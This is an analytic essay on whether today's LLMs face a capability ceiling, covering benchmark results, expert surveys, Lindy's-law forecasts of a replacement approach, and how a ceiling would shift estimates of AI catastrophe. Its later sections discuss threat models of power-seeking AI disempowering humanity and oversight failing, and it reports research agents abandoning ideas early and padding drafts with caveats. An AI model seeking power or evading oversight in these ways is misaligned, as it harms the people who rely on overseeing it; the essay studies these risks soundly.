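| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | – | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, corrected problems) |

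*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day. Each score used a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so this is the score to compare with earlier ones. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The difference between the scores therefore comes from the set-up and doesn't show improvement over time.

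The 62.7% score is more relevant to the claim that a transformer can't handle unfamiliar games without special help, and it still leaves a sizeable gap. The 99.9% score is the one to use for claims about the current approach with all its tools, and it suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in managing the model's memory. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

The FrontierMath figures also need correcting, because in June 2026 Epoch fixed errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the launch score of 5% would have risen only to about 9% with those problems excluded. Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the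 Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Scores on a single test can rise because developers target it, so an average over many tests is a better way to check whether progress is slowing. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch finds for the whole period since September 2024. Epoch also found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

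None of this looks like a plateau, though developers' spending on computing power also grew enormously over those years. The index would show a general slowdown fairly quickly, but it could easily fail to show that a single ability of the kind Byrnes describes is missing.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

Sceptics have a good explanation for all these scores. A benchmark that many companies use has to be cheap to run, so a computer has to be able to mark it. As one commenter on Ruthenis's essay wrote, "Hard verification makes for benchmarks that aren't used." Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can mark the result. The popular tests therefore come from the same narrow class of tasks that developers can train on directly, and success on them would be unsurprising whether or not the current approach has a ceiling elsewhere.

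As alternatives, the commenter suggested having models play new computer games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelance websites, or enrol at a remote university and try to graduate. A METR researcher agreed that this was a big limitation of the paper he was working on, and said he would very much like to measure the first two.

ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to the first suggestion a year later, and models' scores on it rose from almost zero to most of the available points in six months. This is evidence against the view that unfamiliar games would stay out of reach. It also fits the sceptics' argument, because developers began targeting the games once they were part of an automatically scored test. Freelance work and a degree are much harder to turn into such a test, because a client or an examiner has to judge the result.

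High scores can also be misleading on checkable tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. But OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly in its own way should fail some of those tests, so a score close to 100% is a little suspicious. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

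Scores on tasks that resemble research were much lower in the same edition of the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* lists several. The best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires reproducing the results of whole astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, which tests work with scientific papers, the best set-up scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for PhD experts. Even at reading analog clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

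These results are limited evidence because they predate the models of summer and autumn 2026. A computer can also mark most of these tasks, so by the sceptics' own argument the scores should rise once developers care about them. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, were at 5% not long ago and have since risen.

The models' failure at METR's evaluation-design task is better evidence, because people had to judge the work. Naam's evidence of slower progress inside OpenAI also concerns real work. Both results are what one would expect if judgment is the missing ability, but also if judgment is improving later than programming did. It will take results from several more generations of models to separate the two explanations.

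### What experts believe

The figure sceptics quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, although people often repeat the result as a finding about LLMs. A panel of 24 researchers led the study. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the 475 participants were academics and 53% were in North America. The sample may well under-represent the people who build the largest models, who know more about them but also have more reason to believe in them.

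The 76% is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that scaling will fail. If those answers meant a 20% chance of success on average, and everyone else meant 60%, the average respondent would have given scaling about a 30% chance of success, and a ceiling somewhere below AGI roughly 70%. The survey also predates nearly all the scores in the table, and some respondents may not have counted reasoning models as a current approach.

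Surveys about dates are also sensitive to wording. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* describes an earlier survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The two definitions look almost equivalent, differing mainly in that one refers to tasks and the other to occupations.

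The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

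These experts do not expect the fast progress that Lifland and colleagues forecast. However, the institute has found that benchmark results have been ahead of the median expert's predictions, and it thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic came out. The panel's forecasts leave at most a 20% chance of a ceiling that no approach gets past this century, and that 20% also has to cover bans, wars and disagreement about whether AGI has arrived.

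Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, published its third five-yearly report on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, thinks new high-quality data is running short and computing power for leading models costs too much. The phrase "running out of road" is the news outlet's. The panel expects developers to shift their emphasis to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time within the current approach. It describes slower growth in data and computing power, and does not claim that today's systems lack some essential ability.

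*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, and the last is that the next five years should be as surprising as the previous five if the current pace continues.

### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI soon

Those two conclusions are compatible, and most of the survey results that seem to contradict short forecasts can be reconciled with them. The investor Paul Graham, quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, noticed that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries and also believe, from the past rate of discovery, that these will come. Someone who believes both would answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and might still expect AGI by 2032. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United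 Nations telecommunications agency, cites a TIME interview that similarly puts AGI five to ten years away, given a few big breakthroughs beyond today's LLMs. Ruthenis himself thinks few insights are missing and guesses 5 to 15 years.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Some people saw run-time reasoning as a new discovery and others saw it as another thing to scale, so its arrival could confirm both that scaling wasn't enough and that progress hadn't stopped. The forecasts also concern different milestones, and most of those with very short timelines are about automating AI research, not AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

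### How probable a ceiling is

The survey and the benchmark results can be combined with Bayes' rule. Let $R$ be how many times more likely the results of 2025 and 2026 would be if the current approach had no ceiling below AGI than if it had one. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{ceiling}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{no ceiling}\mid\text{results})}=\frac{1}{R}\times\frac{P(\text{ceiling})}{P(\text{no ceiling})}$$

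The calculation starts from the rough 70% in the AAAI survey. The probability stays at 70% if $R$ is 1, as the strictest version of the sceptics' reply implies. It falls to 54% if $R$ is 2, 32% if $R$ is 5, and 19% if $R$ is 10.

An $R$ of 1 is hard to defend, because sceptics did expect AI systems to keep failing some of these tests, and Ruthenis expected little improvement on long tasks. A value as high as 10 would be justified only if scores on checkable tasks were a fair sample of everything AGI requires, and they aren't. Values between 1.5 and 7 give a probability of about 25% to 60% that there is a ceiling below AGI, on a demanding definition of AGI.

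A probability of 10% to 35% seems more reasonable for a ceiling low enough to prevent the current approach from automating nearly all AI research. Computers can check the results of much of that work, and METR's investigators saw no major obstacle to another year of progress at Anthropic. Going below 10% would require confidence that AI systems' judgment will improve as their programming did, and there is little public evidence for that. Both ranges are subjective, and someone who started from a different survey could move either by 10 or 20 percentage points.

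More failed predictions of a ceiling would not narrow these ranges much. Even if the current approach has a ceiling, every prediction of a lower one will fail, so the record up to that point will look the same as if there were no ceiling. Results from several generations of models on work that people have to judge, such as designing evaluations or choosing research directions, would help more. If those results stayed flat while the Epoch index kept rising, the sceptics' case would become much stronger.

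## How soon a different approach could replace today's models

If the current approach can't produce transformative AI, the date of its arrival depends mostly on how long it takes someone to find a replacement and build it at full scale. People who expect the current approach to fall short often assume that this would take decades. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that limit for the sake of argument and tries to estimate how long the replacement would take.

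### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back the branch leading to AGI would have to split from the one leading to LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. LeCun would also keep deep learning and drop only LLMs. Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. On these views, the missing advance would be about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

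To estimate when such an advance might come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If $T$ years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within the next $t$ years is

$$P(\text{advance within } t) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for a replacement is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within a little over five. Alexander notes that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

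That comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because it sets the earliest quarter of one distribution against the typical outcome of another. The median dates are 2035 and 2042, a substantial delay of seven years. But he only needs to show that a ceiling wouldn't push AGI into the indefinite future, and a 25% chance is enough for that.

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this assumption famous. If nine years have passed since the last advance, the next one comes within three years only if at least nine-twelfths of the gap is behind us, which has a one in four chance.

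Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gets the same result in a different way. Suppose advances arrive at a constant rate of $k$ per year, but nobody knows $k$, and every value from zero up to some maximum $K$ is equally likely. For a known $k$, the chance of seeing no advance for $T$ years is $e^{-kT}$. Averaging over all the possible rates gives roughly $1/(KT)$ once $KT$ is large, so the chance that a gap of $T$ years lasts another $t$ is

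$$\frac{S(T+t)}{S(T)} = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

where $S$ is the averaged chance. The rate itself never changes in this derivation, but a long wait is evidence that it is low. Nine years without another transformer is therefore a reason to expect a longer wait, and doesn't mean that the next advance is due.

### Which advance to count from

Alexander's list of landmark discoveries allows several choices of $T$, and they lead to very different forecasts:

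| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time reasoning (2024) | 2 | 67% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 6% | 14% |

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Alexander published the essay, quickly found this weakness. One asked what had happened in 2010, since faster chips made bigger networks possible around then but the networks' design changed little. This reader suggested using ResNet, a 2015 design, instead, which would make $T$ 11 years. Another pointed out that someone using the law in 2018 would have predicted the next transformer-sized advance in about a year. Alexander's method should predict too short a wait half the time, so a miss like that doesn't refute it, but it does show how little information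 a single date provides.

A third reader objected that Lindy's law suits something that ends once, whereas discoveries keep coming, so a Poisson process (events that arrive at random at some average rate) would fit better. This uses more of the data, but the result still depends on which advances count. If only deep learning and the transformer count, there have been two in the 59 years since 1967, and at that rate the chance of another is 13% by 2030 and 29% by 2036. If the three later landmarks on Alexander's list all count, there have been three in the 16 years since 2010, and the chances rise to 53% and 85%. The right rate depends on how big the missing piece is, and nobody will know that before finding it.

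### Whether discoveries follow Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the law as a default for people who know nothing else. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that dates its last eruption to 100,000 years ago. An eruption within the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence, but it wouldn't be if the last one had been ten minutes ago. He applies the same reasoning to the growth of AI capabilities, which he dates from 2019, and gets a median of seven more years for the trend and a 22% chance that it changes within two. The law therefore makes a replacement fairly likely soon, but it also makes it fairly likely that nobody will need one for a while.

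Ord is more careful about when to use the law. Guessing that something will last as long again is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the thing is. This is true even for human lives, where the method is terrible because it gives a newborn no time and a 90-year-old another 90 years. The guess is good only if age is nearly all the relevant information, and people know other things about AI research. The law also has an extremely long tail. With $T$ at nine years, there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years, and the average wait is infinite, so only the median and other percentiles are very informative.

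Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides some evidence on whether discoveries follow this pattern. It reports how long notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia stayed open. The times closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week, which contradicts Lindy's law. This is slightly surprising, because conjectures vary in difficulty, and Ord shows mathematically that a mixture of easy and hard problems tends to produce a Lindy pattern. However, there are few data points for the longest waits, where the exponential and Lindy curves differ most, and people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone has solved.

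Over the next decade, it makes little difference whether the forecast uses an exponential curve or Lindy's. An exponential process with a median of nine years gives a 21% chance of replacement within three years and 54% within ten, compared with 25% and 53% under Lindy. The estimates diverge later, reaching 88% and 75% after 27 years. A half-life of 117 years would change the forecast far more, lowering the chance within ten years to 6%. But there isn't much reason to apply that number to AI, because the conjectures it comes from are famous partly because attempts to solve them kept failing.

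A more basic disagreement is about what to conclude if LLMs hit a ceiling. Their success is the main reason so many people came to expect AGI soon. If they stalled, that reason would disappear, and it would be odd to keep most of the optimism. Neuroscientists have long studied how the brain learns and still don't know, and a few years of impressive chatbots don't show that we are one insight away from the answer.

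The best reply is that computing power has become much cheaper. Training Chinchilla took an amount of computation within the range of some estimates for a human brain over a lifetime. Many research groups can now afford a run of that size, which hardly any could 15 years ago. If a better learning method needs roughly that much computation, far more people can now look for it by experiment. This is a decent reason to expect a shorter wait than in the past, but it doesn't obviously justify a 53% chance by 2036. Someone who finds the objection persuasive could reasonably say 20%, which is what Lindy's law gives with $T$ at 40 years. Alexander calls his estimate a useful upper bound on the wait, but it isn't one for anyone who takes this view.

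### The alternatives people are funding

Transformer reports that a few well-known researchers have left leading AI companies to build something other than a bigger LLM. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, using JEPA or something like it. The plan has two parts, which could succeed or fail separately. One system learns how the world works by passively taking in images, sounds and words. Another acts and generalizes from the results. This approach changes what the network predicts and learns from, compared with an LLM, but it would still be deep learning and could run on much the same chips. Google DeepMind announced its own plans for very large world models in early 2025. It described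 them as generative, whereas LeCun wants to avoid predicting every pixel. World models already help to train self-driving cars.

Other companies are pursuing reinforcement learning from experience. They would drop most of the human writing from training and have a system learn by trial and error, which is roughly what Sutton wants. Sutton and Andrew Barto described an algorithm called temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, and scientists later found that the brain's dopamine system uses something similar. The problem is the amount of experience required, as Waymo's mileage shows. A good world model would reduce it by letting a system practise in simulation, so companies may well end up combining the two approaches.

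Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, comes closest to what Marcus expects. It also departs furthest from current practice. In the 1970s, researchers built a diagnostic program from hundreds of if-then rules drawn from interviews with doctors, so it lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. A neural network could supply that knowledge, while the rules would keep the reasoning consistent.

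None of these has come close to matching LLMs at general office work or programming. The first two are closely related to today's systems, though, and could run in the same data centres. Developers might also add them to existing models bit by bit, as they did with reinforcement learning, and people would then disagree about whether anything had been replaced. This is a reason to choose a small $T$, since the step needed could be closer in size to run-time reasoning than to deep learning.

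### What could shorten the wait

It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that time to scaling up. It argues that because the data centres now exist, any leading company willing to bet on a new approach found in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. That is plausible as far as chips go, but the new approach might also need data or simulated environments that nobody has built, and engineers have spent years tuning their software for transformers.

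Alexander also expects the growth of the field to help. Growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and AI research has grown unusually fast. If the number of researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the next nine years will contain far more research work than the last nine. If the wait depends on the amount of work and not on calendar years, its median would then fall to a little over three years. This estimate is too optimistic because it ignores ideas getting harder to find. It also counts all research, although most of the new researchers are improving LLMs and not doing work that could lead to a replacement.

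AI might also speed up the search for an alternative to LLMs. METR's finding that AI has accelerated Anthropic's research mostly concerns improvements to LLMs rather than that search. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more relevant test. The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has shifted away from what the model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for renting chips.

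The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, so even specialists underestimated them here.

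The two agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Both agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

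This is about the worst way to fail when searching for a replacement approach, because the search consists largely of noticing that an idea isn't working, finding out whether the idea or the test was at fault, and starting again with a different idea. The agents had the tools to start again with a clean context but rarely used them for that.

The evidence is still limited, as there were only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers, which they may have preferred. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, went wrong in many of the same ways, although this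 agent overspent instead of underspending and found a better dataset. Stronger models have come out since, but METR's later finding that models couldn't design useful evaluations suggests the weakness remains.

For now, AI seems likely to speed up the testing and scaling of new ideas more than the search for them. If the current approach has a limit, poor research judgment is one of the more likely ones. In that case, people would have to find the replacement themselves, though AI would still be very good at helping with the engineering.

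### What could lengthen it

Alexander thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing new approaches while spending on LLMs still gets results. Once scaling stops improving the models, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, before progress resumes where it left off. This depends on one of those proposals working. It is a much bolder claim than his Lindy estimate, which gives only a 5% chance of a suitable advance within six months.

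A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted this, because smaller companies that can't afford to compete on scale have effectively hit the wall already. They have good reason to try the unusual proposals now, but none has produced a system that overtakes the leaders. This is some evidence that none of the proposals could easily replace today's models, but it is weak because a small company can't show how its method would perform with a thousand times as much computing power. Another reader thought the companies would have longer to search than Alexander implies, because a wall would appear first in pretraining, and further training of existing models could keep products improving for about a year. This reader expected a delay spread over 6 to 12 months.

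Losing investment would delay a new approach more than a slow change of direction would. One reader predicted that if AI progress stalled, the world economy would crash and investment in AI would fall by orders of magnitude until something new attracted it back. Someone replied that investors waited when scaling briefly seemed to stall around 2024, and that people would still want more data centres to run existing models. Both could be right, but about stalls of different lengths. The person who replied accepted that a stall of several years would hurt the economy, and Lindy's law predicts a wait of several years.

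The airspeed record shows what can happen when funding stops. According to Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of engine each reached their limit and were replaced by a better one, until ramjets levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody wanted to pay for a successor, so the record still stands. Better AI has far more potential customers than faster aircraft do. Existing data centres would survive a funding crash, but researchers working on unproven alternatives might lose their salaries.

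### The chance by a given date

A forecast that allows for a ceiling has to combine two cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the current approach has a ceiling below transformative AI, $F(t)$ the chance of transformative AI within $t$ years if it doesn't, and $s$ the time needed to scale up a replacement. Using Lindy's law for the search, the overall chance is

$$P(t) = (1-q)\,F(t) + q\,\frac{t-s}{T+t-s}\qquad (t>s)$$

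The inputs in this example are illustrative and should not be relied on as estimates. Counting from 2026, it assumes that without a ceiling the chance is 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2036, that $T$ is nine years, and that $s$ is two years. By 2030, the search has had two years to succeed, which gives 2/11, or 18%. By 2036, it has had eight years, which gives 8/17, or 47%.

The missing piece might also be two advances, say a better world model and a way to keep learning after training. If both arrive at the same unknown rate, averaging over that rate as Ord does gives the square of the chance for one advance:

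$$P(\text{two advances within } t) = \left(\frac{t}{T+t}\right)^2$$

The answer is the same if people look for the two in parallel and each has its own unknown rate.

| Probability of a ceiling | One advance, by 2030 | One advance, by 2036 | Two advances, by 2030 | Two advances, by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 64% | 22% | 51% |
| 1 | 18% | 47% | 3% | 22% |

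Even if today's models are certain to hit a ceiling, the chance that a different approach replaces them by 2036 is almost even if it needs only one advance. If it needs two, replacement by 2030 is very unlikely, and the chance by 2036 falls by more than half, to 22%. These estimates assume that developers scale up only once, at the end. If they had to scale up the first advance before they could see what else was missing, the chance by 2036 would fall to 16%.

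The other inputs matter too. With a ceiling certain and one advance needed, changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up takes one year instead of two | 25% | 50% |
| The advance is as big as deep learning ($T$ = 16) | 11% | 33% |
| The success of LLMs says little about the next step ($T$ = 40) | 5% | 17% |
| A funding collapse halves the pace of the search | 10% | 31% |
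| Serious work on alternatives starts only in 2029 | 0% | 36% |

Today's AI is best placed to help with scaling up, but faster scaling up makes only a modest difference by 2036. The size of the missing advance makes a very large difference, and it is the input with the least evidence.

The survey and benchmark evidence supported a $q$ of roughly 25% to 60% for a ceiling below a demanding definition of AGI. If the illustrative dates apply to that kind of AI, the one-advance case gives 27% to 35% by 2030 and 60% to 72% by 2036. Published forecasts can't directly replace $F$, because some already allow for a ceiling. Lifland's distribution does so in its long upper tail, so using it for $F$ would count part of the delay twice.

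## How much a ceiling lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe

A ceiling on the current approach lowers the probability of catastrophe by a given date by roughly the same proportion as it lowers the probability that dangerous AI arrives by then. The reduction could be large for a forecast that ends in 2036, but it is close to zero for one that covers the next thousand years, because people would have so long to find a different approach.

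### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If extremely powerful AI is built, humanity could still survive through alignment, in which the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. If alignment fails, humanity could survive through oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

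The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom doesn't count. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that each layer works when all the earlier ones have failed, then

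$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, stopping at the first head. Humanity is lost only if all four land tails.

Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the chance of a technical plateau set to 50%.

| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction with a 50% technical plateau |
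|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 36.5% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 25.2% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 12% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Raising the probability of a technical plateau from 10% to 50% is a big change of mind about the science, but it lowers the alignment fan's risk by less than half. The other three layers all fail together 24% of the time, and a higher chance of a plateau only reduces how often humanity has to rely on them, from 90% of the time to 50%. To get the total risk down to 1% through a technical plateau alone, the alignment fan would have to be about 96% sure of one.

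Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about the two plateaus combined. If the chance that at least one plateau occurs is at most 80%, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist. Keeping the probability of catastrophe under 5% then requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. The alignment fan is fairly hopeful about both but only 70% confident that one of them will work, so even with an 80% chance of a plateau, the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

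Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different breakdown with the same property. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability $p_1$. If it does, it takes over the main decisions with probability $p_2$. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability $p_3$, and if they start out right, they later go wrong beyond correction with probability $p_4$:

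$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1\,p_2\,\big[\,p_3+(1-p_3)\,p_4\,\big]$$

Everything is multiplied by $p_1$, so halving it halves the result.

The two economists also suggest values that would reproduce the published estimates of well-known people, though they stress that the values are their own illustrations. For LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01%, they use 50% for $p_1$ and 1% for each of the others. With these values, the risk would rise only to 0.02% even if transformative AI were certain to arrive. Someone who shared the alignment fan's view of the other layers would need to be 99.96% sure of a technical plateau to reach an estimate of 0.01%. LeCun can't be nearly that sure, since he founded a company to build what comes after LLMs. His low estimate must come mainly from confidence that people will be able to control advanced AI.

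### Temporary and permanent ceilings

Claiming that AI will reach a technical plateau is much stronger than claiming that current architectures have a ceiling. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so the plateau has to hold for every approach anyone tries in that time. It also has to rule out both AI that could destroy humanity on its own and AI that terrorists could use to do so.

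AI could still cause a catastrophe if it stopped short of superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs at roughly human level could be dangerous enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and its weapons. Human-level machines could exist in such numbers even if, as one argument for a plateau holds, intelligence consists of too many separate abilities for "superintelligence" to mean anything. The human brain is a physical object, so a permanent plateau below human level would mean that engineers could never reproduce what evolution produced.

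Cappelen and colleagues discuss doubts about LLMs, including the shortage of human text and the view that scaling can't produce planning. They say these doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

The chance of a technical plateau is the chance that LLMs hit a ceiling multiplied by the chance that no other approach gets past it for thousands of years, so a person who thinks LLMs have a 50% chance of hitting a ceiling shouldn't enter 50% for a plateau. If the last comparable advance was nine years ago, Lindy's law gives a 0.9% chance of finding no replacement in the next thousand years. If it was 40 years ago, the chance is 3.8%. Lindy's law is not reliable over a millennium, and it assumes that a replacement is possible, so a more cautious figure might be 10%. Multiplying that by a 25% to 60% chance of a ceiling below a demanding definition of AGI gives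 a 2.5% to 6% chance of a technical plateau, which is less than the 10% the alignment fan started with. The drop from 21.6% to 12% applies only to someone who expects a permanent ceiling on all AI.

The long period also makes the later layers more likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight would have to be nearly perfect, because small risks add up over thousands of years. Suppose dangerous AI, once it exists, has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If a ceiling delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040, the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 falls from 2% to 1%, but the risk by 3030 falls only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

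So a temporary ceiling can halve one estimate and leave another almost unchanged, even though both describe the same future. Even if the eventual risk were the same, ten more years without a catastrophe would still matter a great deal to the people who lived through them.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long.

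| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at some tasks that give power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would do for it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
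| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, in the sense of destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but the 2021 breakdown shows where a ceiling would matter.

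A ceiling mainly affects the first premise, that this kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070. The other five multiply to 7.9%, which is the estimated risk if the first premise is true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly treats timelines as a precondition, and misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. A good argument that LLMs are limited does not affect those separate claims.

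A ceiling also might not lower the probability of Carlsmith's first premise below his estimate of 65%. Suppose that a ceiling is certain and that scaling up a replacement takes two years. If one advance as big as the transformer is enough, Lindy's law gives an 82% chance of a replacement by 2070, and the total risk is 6.5%. If two such advances are needed, the chance is 68% and the total risk is 5.4%. If one is enough but the last comparable advance was 40 years ago, the chance is 51% and the total risk is 4%. Two of these three totals are higher than Carlsmith's 5.1%, although he didn't assume a ceiling. His 65% dates from 2021, when most forecasters expected advanced AI to take longer than they do now.

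For a fairer comparison, suppose that without a ceiling the chance of feasibility by 2070 is now 95%, which makes the total risk 7.5%. If a ceiling were certain, it would reduce that risk by 13% to 46%, depending on how hard it is to find the replacement.

Even that reduction may be too large. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to beat the best people only at some tasks that give power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Current models could meet this condition while stuck well below AGI, in which case the ceiling wouldn't affect his estimate.

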